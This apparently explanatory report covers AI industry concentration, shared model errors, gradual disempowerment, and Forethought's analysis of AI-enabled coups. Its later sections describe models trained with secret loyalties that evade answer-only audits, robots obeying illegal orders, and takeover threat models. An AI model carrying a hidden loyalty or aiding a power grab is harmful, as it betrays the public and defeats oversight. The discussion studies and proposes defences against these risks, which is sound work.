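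Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. If training runs had kept growing 4.1 times a year, as INET expected, they would have passed 10²⁷ by now. Most Claude models used less than 10²⁶. At the prices above, the training run alone for any of these models would have cost under $140 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford.

This worries some people who want AI to spread slowly. In the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring very large clusters of chips, and that smaller clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply notes that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the most capable ones may well have used more.

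IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train most of that year's Claude models. Whether this is good for competition depends on who has the better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers, the article says, though he cannot see their data. If he is right, a rival with the same chips but without Anthropic's methods would get a worse model. Rivals can buy the chips, but they can get the methods only by reading published work, hiring people who know them or working them out themselves.

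Small teams find many of the methods used to train leading models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing it took to develop each one. About half could each have been developed with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. But among the innovations that needed significant resources, the computing required had doubled every year.

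Some methods also help large firms more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer used computing about 6 times as efficiently as the design it replaced in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, 28 times at 10¹⁷ and, by extrapolation, about 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 model. A developer with little computing power could therefore gain much less than Google from the same published method.

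Developing a model that is a few months behind the best has become fairly cheap, but developing the best one is still very expensive. A four-month delay hardly matters to a firm that wants to automate its customer service. It could matter a great deal if the leading model is good at finding flaws in other people's software, or if a small group has exclusive access to it.

### Nvidia buys the place where open models live

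Open-weight models are the main check on the frontier developers, and most people get them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027.

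Nvidia already dominates the market for AI chips. As the owner of Hugging Face, it could give more prominence to models that run best on its own chips, or learn early which rival chips developers are trying out. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and says it will keep working with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). If it broke that promise, developers could easily copy the models to another site, but it would be hard to get millions of them to agree on which one.

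The inquiry is part of an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are also looking at a $20 billion deal with the chip start-up Groq, in which Nvidia licensed the technology and hired the top executives without buying the company, possibly to avoid a merger review. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials also want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. That would let Nvidia use its power over one product to gain power over others. None of this shows that Nvidia has broken the law. France is conducting its own antitrust investigation.

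Such tactics are a single-company risk, and a regulator could ban them, but the dependence on one chip supplier would remain. Reducing that dependence requires competing chips. Google mostly uses its own, and AMD has signed large contracts with several AI developers. Both still depend on TSMC to manufacture their chips, as Nvidia does.

### What a bust might do

Firms are spending all this money on the assumption that AI will earn enough to cover it. If it doesn't, the industry could become more concentrated. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator (the Federal Communications Commission), warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the railway age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

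Under the fixed-cost formula, if the market's yield drops from $30 billion to $15 billion and staying at the frontier still costs each firm $6 billion, only two of the five firms can keep paying for it. Hyperscalers could cover losses for years from advertising, retail or office software. A developer that rents its chips and depends on investors' money could not, and the company it rents from might be the obvious buyer.

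Past busts have sometimes concentrated an industry and sometimes helped new firms enter. After the panic of 1893, bankers reorganised many bankrupt American railways into a few large systems. After the dot-com crash, telecoms companies sold off fibre-optic capacity cheaply, which benefited a generation of internet start-ups. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that AI lacks the conditions that spread the benefits so widely in earlier cycles. It identifies open-weight models as a possible exception. Like the fibre, they could remain useful after their developer went bankrupt, because anyone with a copy could go on using and improving them. But running them would still take chips, most of which the hyperscalers would own.

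## 2021 to 2026: Harms that need no misconduct by any one firm

Some harms of few-firm concentration can occur without any company making a mistake, unlike the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which began with one company's error. When many employers, banks or governments rely on the same few AI systems, they can all go wrong at once, which is called correlated failure, even if each chose sensibly and every supplier is honest. Ordinary people can also slowly lose influence as companies and governments come to need them less.

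### A better algorithm that makes hiring worse

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the applicants or buy a ranking from a software vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

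Suppose one applicant in a long list is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A recruiter puts her first 50 percent of the time and the algorithm 70 percent of the time. Otherwise she lands at a random place in the list, and the firm almost certainly never gets to her. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| The firm's method | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
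| Recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms buy it, and each has a 35 percent chance of hiring her. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have had a 37.5 percent chance. Two recruiters both miss her only 25 percent of the time, because one often finds her when the other doesn't, while the shared algorithm makes both firms miss her 30 percent of the time.

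This happens only in a fairly narrow range, when the algorithm finds her between 67 and 75 percent of the time. Above that range, sharing the algorithm would beat using two recruiters. Below it, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to keep its recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists however good the recruiters are, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a list must still be better on average than the second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it judges less accurately. They did not show that any real hiring software falls in the range.

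The applicant has more to lose than the firms. The chance that all ten employers would miss her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, if they used their own recruiters, but about 30 percent if they all used the algorithm. Applying to another fifty employers wouldn't help her unless some of them judged applicants differently.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on this harm. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) When each firm picks the method that suits it best, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible mix of methods, for any number of firms and algorithms. In the example above, the best mix is one recruiter and one algorithm, which would find the outstanding applicant 85 percent of the time instead of 70.

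The limit holds only if each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. If that condition fails, for example because software is badly biased against good applicants, the loss can be any size. The researchers call their result "rather reassuring", and for employers it mostly is. But it measures only the total quality of the people hired, not whether the same people are rejected everywhere.

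### Different models, same mistakes

Employers can remedy this by buying from different vendors only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. Systems that share training data or an underlying model may give similar outputs whoever sells them, a possibility that Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied in *Picking on the Same Person*.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's public leaderboard, HELM. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had got wrong, since two good models will agree on the right answers. On HELM, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent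 if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Coming from the same company explains some of the similarity between models. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed about 7 points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same basic design agreed about 8 points more often. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, while a typical increase in one model's accuracy added about 5, even when the models came from different companies. Splitting a developer in two might therefore do little to make models' mistakes more varied, especially if both halves kept trying to improve on the same benchmarks.

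These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent test-takers would agree more often than random guessers. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well share more of their mistakes if accuracy does make models more alike.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the scores to simulate employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the employers used one model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the employers were spread across different models, about 20 percent got none. That is still far more than the 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) expected if 20 employers chose independently at random, though some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

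The results differ when employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill. In a second simulation, 30 employers with one job each hired from 60 applicants, so 30 people found work whatever the method. Those people got jobs they liked better when all the employers used one model, because the favoured applicants could choose among many offers. A single model also gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere. With one model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. Employers did worst with a single model and best with the newest model from each company. Those newest models are more alike than a random selection, but also more accurate.

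So for applicants as a group, monoculture is not plainly bad. It's bad for the people the model underrates, who get no second opinion.

### What a single bank cannot see

Financial regulators have the same worry about banks. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, cites an official survey from November 2024 in which about three quarters of British financial firms already used AI. Shelby argues that when a whole sector builds on a few models, its firms share a dependence that no single firm can see or fix on its own.

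Suppose ten banks use one developer's model to check payments for fraud, and each names the same second developer as its backup. If the first developer's service goes down, all ten banks will turn to the second at once, and it may not have the capacity to serve them. Each bank's plan looks sound by itself, so only someone who can read all ten will notice the problem.

A model can also fail while it is still running. Shelby describes a lender that expands to a new group of customers. Its credit model keeps scoring every application on time, but the scores get steadily less accurate. Software that checks only whether the model is running will not detect the problem. The developer can cause the same problem by changing the model, and many lenders could then start misjudging the same kind of borrower in the same week.

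British authorities have started to look at the sector as a whole. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named the concentration of AI suppliers as a possible risk to the financial system. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, began a review that also raised the dependence on a few AI suppliers. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyberattacks, which reinforced their existing expectations of firms, including that they oversee outside suppliers.

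If a supplier's failure would threaten the financial system, the Treasury can also designate it a "critical third party", which brings it under the financial regulators' supervision. Commentators expect the Treasury to designate large AI and cloud companies. Supervision could make these suppliers more reliable, but banks would be just as dependent on them.

Having more suppliers would help with outages, as long as they didn't all rent the same data centres. It would help much less with bad judgement, since models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

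### Gradual disempowerment

Monoculture harms people whom an algorithm misjudges. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that could affect nearly everyone, even if AI never improves suddenly and nobody tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, markets and culture serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
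2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI can pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry lobbies for weaker laws.
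6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or change what happens, perhaps permanently.

The second step matters most, because people rarely notice how much influence they have just by being needed. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. A government that needs soldiers must avoid antagonising their families, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did the work and the fighting, people could still vote, but a government would have much less to lose by ignoring them.

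The nearest real example is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or similar income and can give its citizens less attention. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty as a result. The claim is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. Norway is also rich in oil and has remained a democracy, though it was one long before it found oil. Rentier states are therefore decent evidence that governments can become less answerable when they don't need their people's taxes, though the evidence that they must become poor or cruel is weak.

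### Would more AI companies prevent it?

Most of the argument holds for any number of AI companies. A firm that replaces its staff to keep up with its rivals will do so whether it can buy AI from three suppliers or three hundred. More suppliers would probably make AI cheaper and speed up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues treat competition as one of the main causes, because companies and countries that insist on close human oversight may lose to those that don't.

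Concentration affects who gains the influence that the public loses. If a government collects $80 of every $100 in taxes from workers, a general strike would be a disaster for it. If workers instead pay $10 and AI companies pay $90, the government could withstand the strike. If three equal companies pay the $90, each contributes $30, and the government can hardly refuse any of them a favour. If three hundred companies pay it, none has that much influence, but the workers still contribute only $10. Breaking up the AI companies would therefore reduce each company's influence without restoring the public's.

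Spreading ownership among many people would help more than having many companies. One AI company would give everyone an income if its shares were spread evenly over the population, which a hundred companies owned by the same few thousand people would not do.

The state could instead tax AI and pay people directly, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem to the state, because people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. The tax in *Position* has the same weakness, since the government would depend on AI revenue much as a rentier state depends on oil. *Position* proposes passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to care.

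### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

The main objection is that people will still own the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that the income would then go to the owners of capital. If AI does what its owners want, a small group of shareholders, executives and officials would stay in charge, and power would be extremely concentrated among humans. The essay estimates that this outcome is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite AI that follows its owners' wishes.

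This makes concentration in a few firms a kind of safeguard. According to the essay, a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most, and they could agree to stop if they saw that they too were about to lose control. The essay's most convincing version of the opposite case requires about 20 frontier developers, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of companies adapting the models, which would make an agreement much harder to reach. Having more firms might therefore spread power more widely among people but also make it more likely that all of them lose it.

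Kulveit replied that owning something on paper may not mean controlling it. Property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, and Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it spends them. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power gradually, since Parliament fought a war against one of them and executed him. The objection is fair, but most people own little capital and would lose their influence on either account.

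Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that people would fight back. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change encourages the next, and nothing pushes the other way. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, and fear of losing jobs could likewise start strikes and political movements before AI has replaced many workers. Such conflict could suddenly change society's course in ways that a forecast of gradual change leaves out.

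Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people would notice and resist, and answered that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion. The success of resistance probably depends on its timing. A strike is a serious threat while employers still need their workers, so an early movement has a much better chance than a late one.

### What 272 experts thought

Nobody can yet measure a loss of influence that lies mostly in the future, but researchers have asked experts how likely it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214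 people completed all three.

For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once on the assumption that nobody takes new precautions and once on the assumption of practical, affordable ones. These were the five risks they rated most severe:

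| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth, but the gap between first and fourth is too small to be meaningful. When all the experts named their three most worrying risks, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

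The experts expected precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by 7 percentage points and from racing by almost 10, even though racing started lower. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are also well placed to collect its benefits. The survey did not ask whether more firms would help. Adding competitors might well reduce power centralisation but increase racing, and both risks rank near the top.

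The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and they rated risks in their own fields, which may be the ones that worry them most. Specialists also tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The 95 percent confidence interval for power centralisation is 12.1 to 24.8 percent. The definition covered the concentration of power and resources in any group with access to powerful AI, including a government, and the resulting inequality, so a high score is not specific to a handful of companies.

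In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for the same 24 risks and found that almost none acknowledged power centralisation. By contrast, 85 percent of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample acknowledged discrimination. The sample left out companies that were still private in December 2025, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company may worry about a risk without writing about it. A company can describe what it is doing about discrimination in its own products, but it can't fix an industry's concentration by behaving well, and it has little reason to tell investors that companies like it have too much power.

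## 2024 to 2025: Could one developer's leaders seize power, and would rivals stop them?

In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders feared that the head of a successful AI company could become a dictator, but they never explained how that would happen. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, tried to explain it in 2024 and 2025. They also asked whether one leading AI project would be safer than several, a question the 2013 race model had addressed for accidents. Forethought was mainly worried about people seizing power.

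### Why coups need helpers

Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In most, officers took over by force or the threat of it. A head of state can also seize power by removing checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists, which political scientists call an executive coup. Venezuela's slide from democracy to authoritarian rule is a well-known case.

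Both kinds require many helpers. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson explained the military kind with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will support whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, soldiers fall in line and the plotters do win. A tenth of the army may be enough, because the rest don't know what their comrades think.

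A ruler also needs people's cooperation after the coup. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back. In a mature democracy, plotters would rarely take power in the first place, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too.

Sufficiently capable AI could replace the people whose help a coup would otherwise need. Robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, and software could replace officials who might leak a plan or workers who might strike. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in this way. Gradual disempowerment also starts with people losing their usefulness, but it can happen without anyone plotting to seize power.

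The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. The AI would have to outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers. Robot armies don't exist yet, and hacking is the most advanced of these abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to fix them in time.

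### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identified three things that would make such a coup easier. One is AI that openly obeys a leader. Suppose a country that fears war buys robots to replace its soldiers. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow presidential orders. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the president and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. In a crisis, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. This could happen even if the president was not planning a coup when the country bought the robots.

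A company's chief executive has no claim to command an army and would probably need AI with a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines this as a model that somebody has deliberately made to serve a particular person or group without disclosing it. The danger grows if AI takes over the work of building AI, because a chief executive could then arrange for each generation of models to pass a secret loyalty to the next without any employee taking part. If the government later used those models to develop or run its weapons, the loyalty could spread to the armed forces. Ordinary security is designed to stop spies and disgruntled employees. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that it works less well against senior leaders, who can often override it.

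Exclusive access means that only a small group can use the most capable AI. Forethought expects access to narrow because rising costs may leave fewer frontier developers, and each developer may let fewer people use its best models. Developers already use new models internally for months before release. If a model were dangerous enough, most employees might lose access too, but the chief executive could demand to keep theirs. A president with exclusive access might have better legal, campaign and propaganda advice than all the opposition parties combined.

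Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers worse. Auditors whose AI is weaker than the company's may be unable to find a secret loyalty, and a president could use superior advice to get obedient AI into the army.

A secret loyalty is mostly a single-company risk, because it depends on a particular leader deciding to betray everyone else. Exclusive access is more a risk of concentration. A better chief executive would be less likely to abuse it, but any successor would have the same opportunity.

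### What Forethought proposed

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into a model. They want independent auditors to look for them, with access to the model's internals and training data. They also say that security rules should apply to even the most senior executives, and that developers should tell outsiders what their unreleased models can do. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

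They also want developers to share their best capabilities with several independent parties. This is harder than it sounds, because a model that could help plotters design weapons could help terrorists as well. The answer they propose varies with the capability:

- Strategic advice should usually be available to the public.
- Advanced hacking ability should go first to the people who protect critical systems.
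- Weapons research should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee it.

Anthropic decided to let selected organisations use its Mythos model before others. The forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* observes that such a release helps defenders but leaves a few private actors to decide who can prepare.

A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Forethought thinks they would still help, partly because a government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself. Safeguards could also help because many people might seize power only if it were easy. For example, a chief executive who would never spend years plotting against auditors might still be tempted if there were none.

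Cotra suggests two legal requirements. Developers would have to put any model they use internally on sale to everyone, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The first requirement would directly limit exclusive access, but it would also put dangerous models on sale sooner. An outside body would need to verify that companies complied with either requirement.

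Requiring AI to obey the law also has a drawback. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. If a state tried to break away today, soldiers would decide which side to support, but if AI ran the army, the AI's designers would have made that decision years earlier, perhaps without realising it. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much.

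### Could a company really do it?

The hardest part of seizing power for a company is obtaining physical force. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup in its own country. The nearest precedent he could think of was an American fruit company that arranged one in a poor country. Arms manufacturers depend on soldiers to use their weapons, and because an army buys from several manufacturers, those companies would have to conspire. With autonomous weapons, a single dominant AI developer would need neither soldiers nor co-conspirators.

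But a developer's main model probably wouldn't control the weapons directly. Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment. A plotter would need hidden control over a large part of this army, even though military engineers who already worry about foreign spies would be inspecting the designs. Davidson thinks this might be impossible. Still, controlling a tenth of the systems could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

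A company might instead build its own weapons. Raising a private army normally takes years and thousands of people, so the state has plenty of time to notice. In Forethought's scenario, however, AI does more weapons research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots build the weapons it designs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a company at the technological frontier might buy up minerals and sites for power stations before anyone else saw their importance.

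Cotra worries that a lead of a few months, which means little today, could become overwhelming if AI research sped up enormously. The police and the army might then need the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026 was far smaller, roughly a doubling, and it concerned software. Even if research becomes very fast, factories and power stations take time to build and are hard to hide.

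Another obstacle is that a chief executive who had a secret loyalty put into a model would have to keep it hidden. Training records, suspicious employees or tests not yet invented could expose it, and somebody might find it five years later in a stored copy. Davidson therefore likes the idea of requiring every developer to deposit copies of its models in a secure place, where investigators could later examine them with better tools. Storing the copies seems fairly cheap.

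Existing tests are not very reassuring. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss when they see only the models' answers. The researchers altered these models themselves, so the results don't show that any company has done this, but they are a good reason to give auditors access to more than the models' answers.

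Filan thought a different danger might deter plotters. If a company could build an AI that hid its loyalty from everyone else, it should wonder whether the AI was hiding something from the company too. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could test the model with methods it had never taught the model to evade. But he agreed that a leader who took the danger seriously would hesitate to push the company's AI into the army.

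### Would the state stop it?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) compares three kinds of project that might gain enough power to govern the world: a private company, a single government and a group of governments. It ranks the company as the least likely to succeed, because the company's own government can monitor it and take control of it by force.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes in which company leaders take control add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to get past its government. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the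 head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company.

These numbers are partly gut feeling, as nonplus says, and so is Davidson's estimate of a 10 percent risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, which he called "very made up". When Filan asked for the reasoning, Davidson suggested a couple of steps with a 40 percent chance each, which would give 16 percent, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because a company and a president could each attempt a coup. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages, and governments rank well above companies.

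A president plotting a coup has several advantages over a chief executive. The president can openly demand obedient AI, with a respectable argument about the chain of command, and doesn't need AI with a hidden loyalty that someone may discover. The state's power is the main protection against a coup by a company, but it becomes the main danger if the head of government is the plotter. Replacing an untrustworthy chief executive would do little to stop a president who could get the same AI from the successor.

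### One Western project or several?

Some Americans, including a congressional commission, have called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The government would merge the leading developers or shut down all but one. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar asked whether that would be wise.

A merger would end the race among Western companies, but they thought the benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams within one project can still race each other and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Companies also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and pointing out the faults in each other's products, and a single project would not face that pressure.

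A merger could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Combining all the computing power might extend the lead, which would leave more time for caution when the most dangerous systems arrived. But China might respond with a merger of its own, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

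They were similarly unsure about theft. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and would probably get the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. The government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, if it wanted to.

They were much more confident about concentration of power. A single project would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president has more time to deal with one project than with five. A leader of the project who plotted to seize power would then have more power available and fewer people able to stop them.

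Davidson and Hadshar concluded that centralising was "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power. They called the conclusion very uncertain and said it might be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulators failed to restrain several companies, or if the dangers of uncontrollable AI and of spreading terrible weapons were greater than the danger of dictatorship. They also thought that how well projects were run mattered more than how many there were.

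They did not accept that a merger was inevitable. As the fixed-cost formula implies, rising costs might leave fewer developers without leaving only one.

### The case for fewer projects

Critics of the analysis made a strong case on the other side. Each project that builds very capable AI takes a chance of building one that nobody can control. If four projects each had a 5 percent chance of doing so, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be

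1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 percent.

A single project would run a 5 percent risk, and it might take more care because it had no rival. If all four projects used the same methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together, so the extra projects would add less risk. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI with its own goals at under 10 percent. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent could accept nearly all of their analysis and still want a single project.

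Critics also doubted that a government could protect several projects as well as one. A thief needs to steal a dangerous model from only one of the companies that have it, so the model is only as secure as it is at the weakest company. Each extra project also employs more people who might leak secrets. If AI becomes as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the usual arguments for competition look much weaker, because nobody would want a dozen private companies to hold such weapons to keep each other in check.

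Forethought argues that if one project might end up governing the world, a group of democratic governments should run it. A company's board was never meant to govern a country, and its largest shareholders represent a small part of society. If one member of the group turned authoritarian, the others could resist. The arrangement would be temporary, with fixed voting shares, and the members would negotiate a better one after a set number of years. Forethought holds these views weakly, as implications of one scenario, and doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall.

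It's unclear what would make such a project keep its promises. When there are several companies, each has to offer its models on decent terms or lose customers. A single project would share its models only because a rule required it, and once it was powerful enough it might ignore the rule. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that looked nearly strong enough to prevent this. A single project would also give all the control to whoever the government of the day appointed. Some of the critics most worried about uncontrollable AI opposed a merger for that reason.

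One middle option is for a single public project to train and test the basic models while many companies adapt and sell them. Another is to require the leading developer to sell rivals any model that took less than a tenth as much effective computing as its best one, which would limit its lead. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed single project could be safer than the lightly regulated companies of 2025, but that several well-regulated projects would probably be safer still.

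### When rivals reduce the risk: an illustrative calculation

Rivals can make a takeover less likely to succeed, but every rival is also another company whose leaders might attempt one. A simple calculation shows how these effects compare. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Let

yearly risk ≈ *n* × *a* × *s*,

where *n* is the number of developers, *a* is the chance that the leaders of any one of them attempt to seize power in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose *a* is 2 percent throughout, and that a developer with no rivals would succeed half the time.

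| Case | Calculation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1 × 2% × 50% | 1% |
| Four developers that cannot check one another | 4 × 2% × 50% | about 4% |
| Four developers that check one another well | 4 × 2% × 10% | about 0.8% |
| The same four, which may also act together | 0.8% + 0.5% × 50% | about 1.05% |

Having four developers instead of one makes the world slightly safer if rivals reduce the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds from 50 to 10 percent. If they reduce it only to 12.5 percent, the risk is the same as with one developer. In general, *n* developers are safer than one only if rivals cut the chance of success to less than 1/*n* of what it would be with a single developer. If rivals can't stop each other at all, the risk with four developers is about four times as high as with one.

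The last row adds a 0.5 percent yearly chance that all four act together. With no rival left to stop them, they succeed half the time. This adds 0.25 percentage points and cancels the whole benefit of having rivals. A head of government who could compel all four companies to cooperate would have the same effect, so the risk doesn't depend on competing chief executives plotting together, which may seem unlikely. PRISM was lawful, but it showed how easily a government can give orders to a handful of companies.

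Two developers would be safer than four if they checked each other equally well, since 2 × 2% × 10% is only 0.4 percent. Davidson thinks two separate developers would provide much of the protection. Each could examine the other's models for secret loyalties, and the army could let one company's AI control a robot while the other's could switch it off. However, two companies might find it easier to collude, and if one failed, the other would have no rival to check it.

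The assumption that every developer is equally likely to attempt a seizure of power may well be wrong. If leaders gave up on trying because rivals would probably stop them, and *a* fell to 1 percent, the risk with four developers would fall to 0.4 percent. If leaders feared that a rival would seize power first, and *a* rose to 3 percent, the risk would be 1.2 percent. If one developer got so far ahead that the others could no longer stop it, its own attempts would again carry the full 1 percent risk, however many competitors it had.

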